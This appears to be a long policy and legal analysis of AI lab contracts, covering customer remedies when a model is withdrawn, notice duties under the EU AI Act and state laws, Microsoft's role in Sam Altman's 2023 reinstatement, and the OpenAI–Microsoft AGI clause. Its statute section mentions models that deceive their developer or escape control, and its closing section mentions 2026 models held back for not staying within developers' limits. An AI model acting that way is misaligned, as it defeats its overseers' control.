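Still, the law makes some allowance for danger to others. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Contracts, a summary that US judges often follow, performance can be impracticable if it would create a risk of injury out of proportion to its benefits. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Hanford v. Connecticut Fair Association* (1918). A fair had agreed to hold a baby show, then cancelled it during a polio epidemic. The court accepted that bringing the babies together would endanger public health and that this could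 excuse the fair.

A lab could make a good case from *Hanford* if its model were helping people cause serious injuries and it had no safer way to stop them. Its case would be much weaker if it paused training because its tests were unclear or because it wanted time for research. Those may be excellent reasons to pause, but they do not make it impracticable to keep a contract. Courts generally excuse a party that breaks a contract to comply with a direct government order, if the party was not at fault. Anthropic's terms also allow it to act at once when the law forbids a service, as happened with the order of summer 2026.

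None of this is much help to a party that owes money. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a car dealer had leased a site for selling new cars shortly before the US government restricted their sale in wartime. The California Supreme Court ruled that he still owed the rent, since the war was foreseeable and the site had other uses. A lab that has rented a data centre and pauses its training is in much the same position, because it can still pay and can use the computers for something else.

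### A customer with a $10 million commitment

Suppose a company promises on January 1 to spend $10 million with OpenAI over the year, under the May 2025 terms. By June 30 it has paid $5 million. OpenAI then gives one day's notice and withdraws the model the company uses. The company spends $1.2 million rewriting its software, pays another lab $600,000 more than it would have paid OpenAI for the same work, and loses $3 million in profit because clients leave.

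The company must first show that OpenAI broke the contract. Its best argument is OpenAI's promise to deliver the services for the whole period, which ConductAtlas (2026) found still in OpenAI's business terms in July 2026. The argument is strong if the order form names the model, but if the form only lists access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI can point to the ones that still work. OpenAI will also rely on its right to suspend. If that right covers the danger OpenAI found, there was no breach, and the company cannot recover any of its losses.

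| Item | Amount | If OpenAI broke the May 2025 agreement | If Anthropic's standard limits applied instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher price of a replacement model | $0.6 million | Probably recoverable | Excluded by name |
| Rewriting the software | $1.2 million | Disputed, since OpenAI may call it an indirect loss | Probably excluded |
| Lost profit | $3 million | Excluded, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or guilty of wilful misconduct | Excluded |
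| Unspent commitment | $5 million | Still due, unless the company ends the contract for cause | Depends on the order, as the standard terms contain no annual commitment |

The company can realistically claim at most $1.8 million, so the limit on damages does not affect the result here. That limit equals what the company paid in the previous 12 months, which is at least $5 million.

The unspent $5 million matters more, and the company could easily lose it by leaving too quickly. When an update seriously reduces what a service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, which then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. But unless a customer ends the agreement "for cause", its whole unpaid commitment falls due immediately, and the agreement does not make clear that leaving because of an update counts as cause. Before leaving, the company should either get OpenAI to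 confirm in writing that it does, or give notice of a serious breach and wait the 30 days that OpenAI has to fix it. OpenAI might fix it by offering a newer model that does the same work.

In the best realistic outcome, the company recovers $1.8 million and does not have to pay the remaining $5 million, but is not compensated for its lost profit. In the worst, it recovers nothing and still owes the $5 million, which it would have to spend on models it likes less. Winning both points would therefore leave it $6.8 million better off than losing both.

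The company might try to get around the ban on recovering lost profits by arguing that OpenAI's deliberate withdrawal of the model was wilful misconduct. Courts usually require more than a deliberate breach. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Noble Lowndes International* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a contract because it was losing money. New York's highest court held that an exception for "willful acts" covered only truly harmful conduct, not a decision to break a contract out of financial self-interest. A court would view a withdrawal meant to protect the public more favorably than the supplier's breach.

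California also limits the liability a company can exclude by contract. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer, the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. The court left companies free to limit what they owe for breach of contract alone. A customer could use this decision if a lab had lied to it or set out to destroy its business, but it would not help the company in the example.

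### What the statutes require

The EU's AI Act is the only AI statute that clearly requires labs to inform business customers. Under Article 53, companies that offer general-purpose models must give anyone who intends to build a system on a model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits, and must keep that information up to date. The Act lists what this includes, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the rules on its use, its release date and the formats it accepts.

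The list includes neither a retirement date nor advance notice of a withdrawal. The hospital software firm could use Article 53 to ask what the model cannot do safely. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a lab should normally answer a request for further information within 14 days. The answer would help the firm choose a model and test a replacement, but it would come much too late in an emergency.

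Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most powerful models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Because the duty is only to inform regulators, a lab could meet it in full without telling its customers.

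A lab's customer may have a stricter duty to give notice than the lab itself. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a firm that withdraws such a system because it breaks those rules will have to inform its distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use it. A company that sells software for emergency triage might have to warn hospitals promptly about a problem it discovered only when the model it relies on stopped responding.

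California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires notice mainly to public officials. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Customers can read the published documents, but only the state's attorney general can seek fines under the law.

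The definition of an incident also leaves out many withdrawals. It covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If testing reveals a serious weakness and the lab switches the model off before anyone is hurt, the law may not require it to tell anyone, including its partners, who would be the most affected.

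New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to report safety incidents to the state, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It does not give customers a right to sue.

Securities law, which protects investors, requires Anthropic, as a listed company, to disclose certain events within four business days, including the departure of its chief executive and any cyberattack on the company that it judges material. The list does not name training pauses or model withdrawals, and there is no general duty to announce all important news immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can sue if what a company left out made its other statements misleading. Anthropic would commit fraud, or something close to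 it, if it told investors that its next model was on schedule after deciding to delay it. If it said nothing about the schedule, it could often wait until its next regular report to disclose the delay.

Securities law also affects how a listed lab can warn its partners. Under Regulation FD, a company that gives important private information to investors who are likely to trade on it must also publish that information. The rule generally doesn't cover ordinary conversations with customers and suppliers, but Amazon and Google are suppliers that also own shares in Anthropic, so Anthropic has to be more careful with them. It can still tell them early about a pause if they expressly agree to keep the news confidential, and insider trading law would then bar them from using it to sell their shares. OpenAI, which is not listed, has fewer of these duties to the public, but it cannot lie to the investors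 who buy its shares privately.

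## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on November 17, 2023. Within five days he was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Microsoft had no board seat and no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it did a lot to bring him back. The episode is a good test of whether a partner can undo a governance decision it has no legal power to block.

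Much of the evidence comes from the trial of Musk v. Altman in the spring of 2026. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in person, and jurors watched recorded testimony from former OpenAI directors and executives. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and cautions that they are a partial record, because Musk's side selected them to support his claims.

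### From the vote to the reinstatement

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley. On November 16 these four voted to remove Altman. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

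Court documents suggest that Microsoft got slightly more warning than the minute or so first reported. According to GeekWire, Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was being removed, at noon Pacific time on Friday. The public announcement followed immediately and said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". On either account, Microsoft had no time to do more than prepare for the news. Brockman lost his board seat the same day and then resigned from the company.

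On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that would take in Altman and his colleagues, and they could register it on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they were still waiting to receive.

Other investors also wanted Altman back. Thrive Capital was among them, according to press reports at the time. It had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The planned sale gave employees a financial reason to want him back too, since their shares might be worth far less if the company's leaders left.

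On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, recounts that on Monday nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever were among the signers.

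Altman spent Tuesday negotiating his return. Late that evening in California, already November 22 in New York, OpenAI announced that he would come back under a new board. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) includes Nadella's own message and one from Altman, who said he was returning "with the new board and w satya's support".

### What the board objected to

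In its announcement, the board gave lack of candour as the reason for removing Altman and did not mention safety. Sutskever had prepared a longer account at the other directors' request. In it, Piedmont Exedra reports, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

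McCauley's recorded testimony was similar. She described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. She and Toner both said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman misled them, Altman said he did not agree.

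People still dispute how much safety had to do with Altman's removal. Shear said publicly during the crisis that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, calls the safety explanation a false story that Altman's allies spread to discredit the directors. He thinks they removed Altman for ordinary misconduct. The allegation he considers most serious is that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had said no such thing.

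The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is evidence against a safety motive, but OpenAI never released a full report. A *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed.

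Directors who rely on the chief executive for information cannot supervise safety if they doubt what he tells them, so candour and safety are hard to separate here. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer and had asked him to assume that their version of the facts was true.

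The board was probably acting on a general loss of trust, including distrust about safety procedures, rather than trying to stop a particular dangerous model. By leaving safety out of its announcement, it gave up an argument it might have used with Microsoft. Investors had accepted that OpenAI might put its mission above their money, but on that Friday they had no way of knowing that the mission was involved.

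### The joint safety board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without that board's approval. Madhyamam, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the users did not know about the test and that Microsoft went ahead although OpenAI had advised against it.

McCauley found out by chance, when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Thezvi writes that Altman allowed the test, but according to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. If Microsoft kept it from him, his silence is easier to excuse, at least until he learned of it.

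Altman also told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. He allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. Thezvi thinks it may have been reasonable to skip the review, but not to misreport legal advice.

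Joint review depends on each company waiting for approval. Microsoft had the model and the computers to run it, so it could start the test without approval. OpenAI's directors could have objected afterwards, but only if somebody told them. A contract could have penalized Microsoft for such a test, for example by suspending its access to the next model, or required either company to report a breach directly to OpenAI's board.

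The India test also weakens Microsoft's complaint, a year later, that Altman's removal took it by surprise. If the reports are right, Microsoft had not given OpenAI's directors the notice that it later expected from them. The directors still owed Microsoft an explanation, but they had some reason to doubt that the company would support them in a dispute about oversight.

### What Nadella was told

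Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and that a director should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards. He wondered whether there had been "jealousies".

Microsoft's first concern, according to The American Bazaar, was whether something like fraud, an ethical violation or a security risk had prompted the board's decision. Microsoft's Copilot assistants used OpenAI's models, so if the board had found a security problem in one of them, Microsoft's customers would have needed to know at once. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff on Saturday that the decision had not resulted from any malfeasance or from the company's safety or security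 practices. The board could have told Nadella the same thing on Friday without revealing who had complained about Altman.

Customers were also worried that they might lose the service. Nadella said of OpenAI in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", which Musk's lawyer treated as an admission of control. Nadella testified that he had been telling customers that "they can count on us", The American Bazaar reports. This is good evidence that customers needed reassurance, though he did not describe any of them losing access.

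### Few legal rights, a lot of leverage

Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI". It was true that Microsoft had no board seat, and the claim about control was a fair description of the legal position. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the investment, later testified that the company had "zero voting rights".

Microsoft had a right to approve certain "Major Decisions" at OpenAI's for-profit arm. These needed the consent of limited partners who had together made more than half of the limited partners' total contributions, and in 2019 Microsoft had contributed 85% of that total. GeekWire's list of these decisions includes changes of structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not the choice of chief executive. The non-profit's board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft.

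Microsoft's right to approve mergers might still have limited the board's options. After the dismissal, OpenAI discussed merging with Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement", according to Sutskever's testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew). Microsoft could probably have blocked such a deal. Dario Amodei had objected to this power in 2019, while working at OpenAI, because it undermined the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it.

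Most of Microsoft's influence came from OpenAI's dependence on it for computing capacity. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion that Microsoft had promised in January, and that much of the investment consisted of cloud computing. Microsoft could have put pressure on OpenAI by delaying the remaining money or the computing, though the messages that GeekWire describes contain no threat to do so.

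Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its employees inside the company. If OpenAI broke up, Microsoft could keep offering products based on the existing models. Nadella told the court that "it all just doesn't disappear" and that Microsoft had "agency."

The job offers put the most direct pressure on the board. Many employees were loyal to Altman before Microsoft offered them anything. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. But resigning would have been a serious risk if it had meant losing valuable shares and starting again without computers. Microsoft could offer to replace the shares and supply the computers, and its licence would let the team continue much of its work. Few other employers could have matched that within a weekend.

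Sutskever's explanation for changing sides fits this account. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". Microsoft made it much easier for the staff to leave, but it did not overrule the board. The directors then had to choose between reversing their decision and keeping control of a company with almost no staff. According to California Insider, Altman has said of the board's legal power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

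### Choosing the new directors

During the negotiations on Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott's answer on Greene was "strong strong no". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

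GeekWire calls this "closer to a shadow veto". Nadella said at the trial that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The choice of Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, partly supports this. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers still joined the board, alongside D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. However, Altman had asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it" before going ahead.

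GeekWire reports that when Nadella was asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, he said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This is a sensible concern for an investor, but a board responsible for a safety mission also needs other skills. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

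Microsoft reportedly wanted a seat on the enlarged board (Fortune, 2023). It got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Meyer (2024), in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*, welcomed the change.

### Would notice have saved the decision or stopped it?

Nadella's testimony partly supports the view that notice would have prevented the collapse. He said that hiring OpenAI's people was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to competitors. Microsoft had taken on what he called "a massive dependency on OpenAI", so it needed OpenAI to be stable, even under a new chief executive. With a day's warning and a convincing explanation, Microsoft might have reassured customers and encouraged OpenAI's staff to stay. According to the WilmerHale summary, the directors acted without warning key stakeholders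 and did not expect to destabilise the company.

The board's handling of its own executives supports the same conclusion. It asked Murati to run the company without telling her why it had dismissed Altman, thezvi writes. At one meeting, she and other executives told the directors that they would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati already had doubts about Altman and might have held the company together if the board had explained its decision, but within days she was helping to bring him back.

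However, the directors expected Altman to fight. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that they had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they thought he would do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected something. They also needed all four of their votes, since the board would have split three to three if one of them had changed sides before November 16. Sutskever did change sides within days of the vote.

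Microsoft's behaviour that weekend supports the directors' fear. Microsoft took about a day to prepare a place for Altman to work, and Nadella told the court that he had wanted to protect Microsoft's investment and fight for it. Even in 2026 he was inclined to blame jealousy or poor communication for the removal. If he still found the directors' reasons unconvincing after hearing the evidence at a trial, he might not have accepted them over the phone in 2023.

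The danger of a leak was greatest before the vote. By Thursday night the board had made its decision and was already telling Murati. If it had also called Nadella then, he might have warned Altman, and the two could have started organising resistance half a day earlier. But the directors would also have had a chance to explain themselves to the one partner that could hire their whole staff. Calling him would have done them little harm, since the resistance succeeded anyway, but they could not have known that on Thursday.

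After the announcement, secrecy could no longer stop Altman from organising. Thezvi attributes the directors' continued silence to their wish to protect Murati, the source of much of their evidence. Protecting her was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but the directors could still have told Microsoft that there was no fraud or security problem and described their complaints in general terms.

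Even a full explanation might have failed if the staff were determined to follow Altman. To make its decision last, the board also needed a successor the researchers would work for and some assurance that their shares would keep their value without him. It had given Murati less than 24 hours to prepare, and by Sunday it was replacing her.

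## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft helped undo the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but under the companies' contract, Microsoft would still lose rights to OpenAI's technology if the board declared that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). This AGI clause is the clearest attempt so far to write a lab's mission into a commercial contract. The two companies rewrote it several times, and little of it remained by the end of April 2026.

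### The original terms

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it chose to license technology it developed before AGI, but not AGI itself.

The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's Charter uses almost the same words. This wording suits a mission statement better than a contract, because "most" work can be measured by jobs, hours or wages. A system that could do nearly all office work but couldn't repair a pipe might meet the definition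 by one measure but not another. OpenAI's board alone had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Futurism, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the partnership would have ended and Microsoft would have lost access to future products. Since OpenAI had offered to license pre-AGI technologies, Microsoft could probably have kept its older models but would have had no right to the AGI. That would still have hurt Microsoft badly, because customers would soon have wanted the newer system.

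### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. According to Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

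Evidence from the trial makes the figure plausible. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, GeekWire reports. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous dossier that cites court filings, divides this into targets of $20 billion for the 2019 investment, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023.

On those numbers, Microsoft would have lost its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn roughly everything Microsoft was owed. That condition makes sense for an investor but has little to do with protecting humanity. A system could replace most workers, or become very dangerous, years before anyone could show that it would earn $100 billion.

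According to California Insider, the target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of adjustments for inflation. Four years of 20% increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion, or to about $156 billion if, as the dossier has it, only the $60 billion portion grew. Nobody has confirmed that the AGI test would have risen with the target. If it did, OpenAI faced a threshold that rose each year, and it did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

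The test still left room for argument. OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of earning the money, so somebody would have had to forecast profits from an unprecedented technology. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI kept the sole right to decide whether they had met the test.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 the companies openly disagreed about the clause. Futurism reported that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft was pressing to remove the clause, according to a report summarised by OODA Loop. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm, and half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on that restructuring.

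OpenAI and Microsoft settled on new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Until the panel did so, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's models still had to run on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, when other companies connected their software to them, though OpenAI could now use any cloud for US national security customers.

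Reaching AGI would no longer end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would face limits on computing power.

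The companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. Altman and Nadella showed in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, The Decoder reports, but billions of dollars now depended on it.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own agreement had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). This may have reassured the two companies' investors, but outsiders still did not know what the definition was.

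### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later, on April 27, the day the Musk trial began, the companies announced changes to the agreement. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) said it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence immediately became non-exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

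OpenAI's payments stayed at 20% of revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The companies did not disclose the cap, which PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts at $38 billion.

| Version | What AGI meant | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose at AGI | What OpenAI paid Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 contract | A highly autonomous system better than humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Probably all rights to AGI and later technology | A capped return on its investment |
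| 2023 agreement, as reported | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI | Disputed, since one source said it would keep everything developed by 2030 | A capped return, with a total target of $92 billion |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, with a panel to verify | Exclusivity, and research rights if AGI came before 2030 | A revenue share until the panel verified AGI |
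| February 2026 statement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | No definition announced | No role announced for the panel | No loss announced; exclusivity had already ended | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a cap |

Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, the technology journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026) also takes the wording on payments to mean that the AGI condition is gone. They are clearly right about the revenue share. But the April announcement did not mention Microsoft's research rights, so a verified declaration of AGI might still end those rights early.

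Both companies had commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft could count on income that an AGI declaration would not interrupt. It could also reduce its dependence on OpenAI, which accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw Microsoft moving towards using models from several suppliers, including Anthropic.

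### A safeguard and a threat

The clause addressed a real concern that OpenAI would struggle to keep its promise to use AGI for everyone's benefit if one company held exclusive commercial rights to the technology. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a May 2023 message in which Musk wrote that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

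But the power to declare AGI also gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations. Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid 20% of it to Microsoft. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have saved it $10 billion a year. Even before the panel existed, Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune. Outsiders could not have told a sincere declaration from a self-interested one, and OpenAI could have benefited from the threat of a declaration without making one.

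A vague trigger also makes planning harder than an early end date does. A hypothetical product might cost Microsoft $3 billion to build and earn $1 billion a year for six years. If each year began with a 20% chance that a declaration would end Microsoft's rights for good, the product would earn about $2.95 billion on average and would not be worth building. If the licence were certain to end after four years, the product would earn $4 billion and would be worth building.

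Microsoft made its largest investment, $10 billion, in January 2023, so it must have found the clause tolerable. It may have thought AGI was far away, or relied on the profit test to delay any declaration of AGI.

### A board, a panel or a date

In principle, a lab's board can protect the mission best, because it can see confidential test results and act on them without asking anyone's permission. An outside panel knows less, and the panel of October 2025 was only meant to check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. It could reject a premature claim, but nothing the companies announced would let it declare AGI if OpenAI had not done so first. That protected Microsoft much more than the public. A fixed date gives no protection tied to the technology, since a system built in 2028 would stay under licence until 2032 however powerful it was.

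For a partner trying to plan, the order is reversed. A fixed date is the most predictable trigger because the partner can budget for it. A panel could be nearly as predictable if it published its tests in advance and applied them consistently, but with secret criteria it would be only slightly more predictable than a board.

A board with the power to declare AGI can abuse it to escape a payment, or fail to use it when it should. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and after November 2023 its directors would have known how hard it was to make an unwelcome decision last. An expert panel makes a false declaration less likely to succeed, provided the companies don't choose experts for the answers they expect. A fixed date leaves the least room for manipulation, although a lab could hold back a finished model until a licence expires, and the two companies can agree to move the date. Microsoft's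 access to OpenAI's models reportedly ran to 2030 before the October agreement extended it to 2032.

A date is therefore the best way to decide when payments stop, because neither side can gain by arguing about what AGI means. OpenAI's board is better placed to decide who may use a dangerous system, since a date is a poor way to settle that, but the company should not save billions of dollars as a result of the board's decision.

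### What the licence requires OpenAI to release

Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology does not by itself oblige OpenAI to release a model it considers unsafe, and neither the October nor the April announcement lists any such duty. Under the April terms, OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. This determines where a product appears first, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch it. The companies have published only summaries of these agreements, so the full contracts could contain undisclosed delivery obligations.

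In an earlier message, from October 2020, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, an early language model, for Microsoft's own products, while keeping "autonomy to release our work ourselves". OpenAI could decide what to offer the public, but it is less clear that it could have stopped Microsoft from using its copy.

The October 2025 terms made this question more pressing because Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. Microsoft might therefore have had a claim to a model that OpenAI had decided not to release. The companies promised "appropriate safety guardrails" only in connection with models built after AGI, and they did not explain who would judge what was appropriate. Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 in India without approval, which showed why it matters who holds a copy of a model.

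OpenAI's decision to hold back a model can still cost Microsoft money through the revenue share. At a 20% share, if the delay reduces OpenAI's revenue by $10 billion, Microsoft receives $2 billion less that year. The cap on total payments may reduce the loss. OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue, which PitchBook expects around 2028. If that forecast is right, a delay in 2027 might only push some of Microsoft's income into 2029, so Microsoft would have less reason to oppose the delay than it would under an uncapped share.

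### Whether the 2026 change removed a real safeguard

Microsoft's wish to get rid of the clause is the best evidence that it mattered. Microsoft would not have spent months bargaining over a term its lawyers thought meaningless. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and the possibility reportedly worried Microsoft. On this reading, the companies gave up a limit on private control of AGI just as Altman thought they were getting close to it.

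There is also good evidence that OpenAI could never have used the clause as its founders intended. The reported profit test would have been very hard to meet. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get all the technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is true, the clause had already lost much of its force. A contested declaration of AGI would probably have led to a long lawsuit, during which OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

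Both readings fit the record if the clause was useful as a threat against Microsoft but not as a safeguard for the public. Even a weak legal claim could have disrupted Microsoft's products for years, so OpenAI could worry Microsoft without winning a lawsuit. But to protect the public, OpenAI would have had to declare AGI and enforce that declaration.

The April amendment also gets too much of the blame. OpenAI had already given up the most important protection, which was that Microsoft would have no right to AGI itself, in October 2025, when it extended the licence to models built after AGI. In April the companies mainly changed who would be paid, for how long, and which clouds could sell OpenAI's products. Ending Microsoft's exclusivity may have helped the mission a little, because it is harder for any one cloud provider to pressure a lab that can sell through several.

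Even in its strongest form, the clause would not have covered many of the dangers that lead labs to withhold models. The test for AGI depended on how much human work a system could do or how much money it could earn. A model that was excellent at breaking into computer networks but mediocre at everything else would not have been AGI under any version of the clause, and Microsoft would have kept its full rights to it.

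## The pauses of 2026: what partners were told and what pausing costs

Labs held back some models in 2026 because they were too good at breaking into computer systems, and others because they did not reliably stay within the limits their developers had set. These concerns had little to do with AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some training or by restricting who could use a model and for what.

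The table lists the main decisions. Customers kept the services they were already paying for, though some had to wait for a better model or do without part of one.

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | What kept running | Who felt it most | When the public learned |
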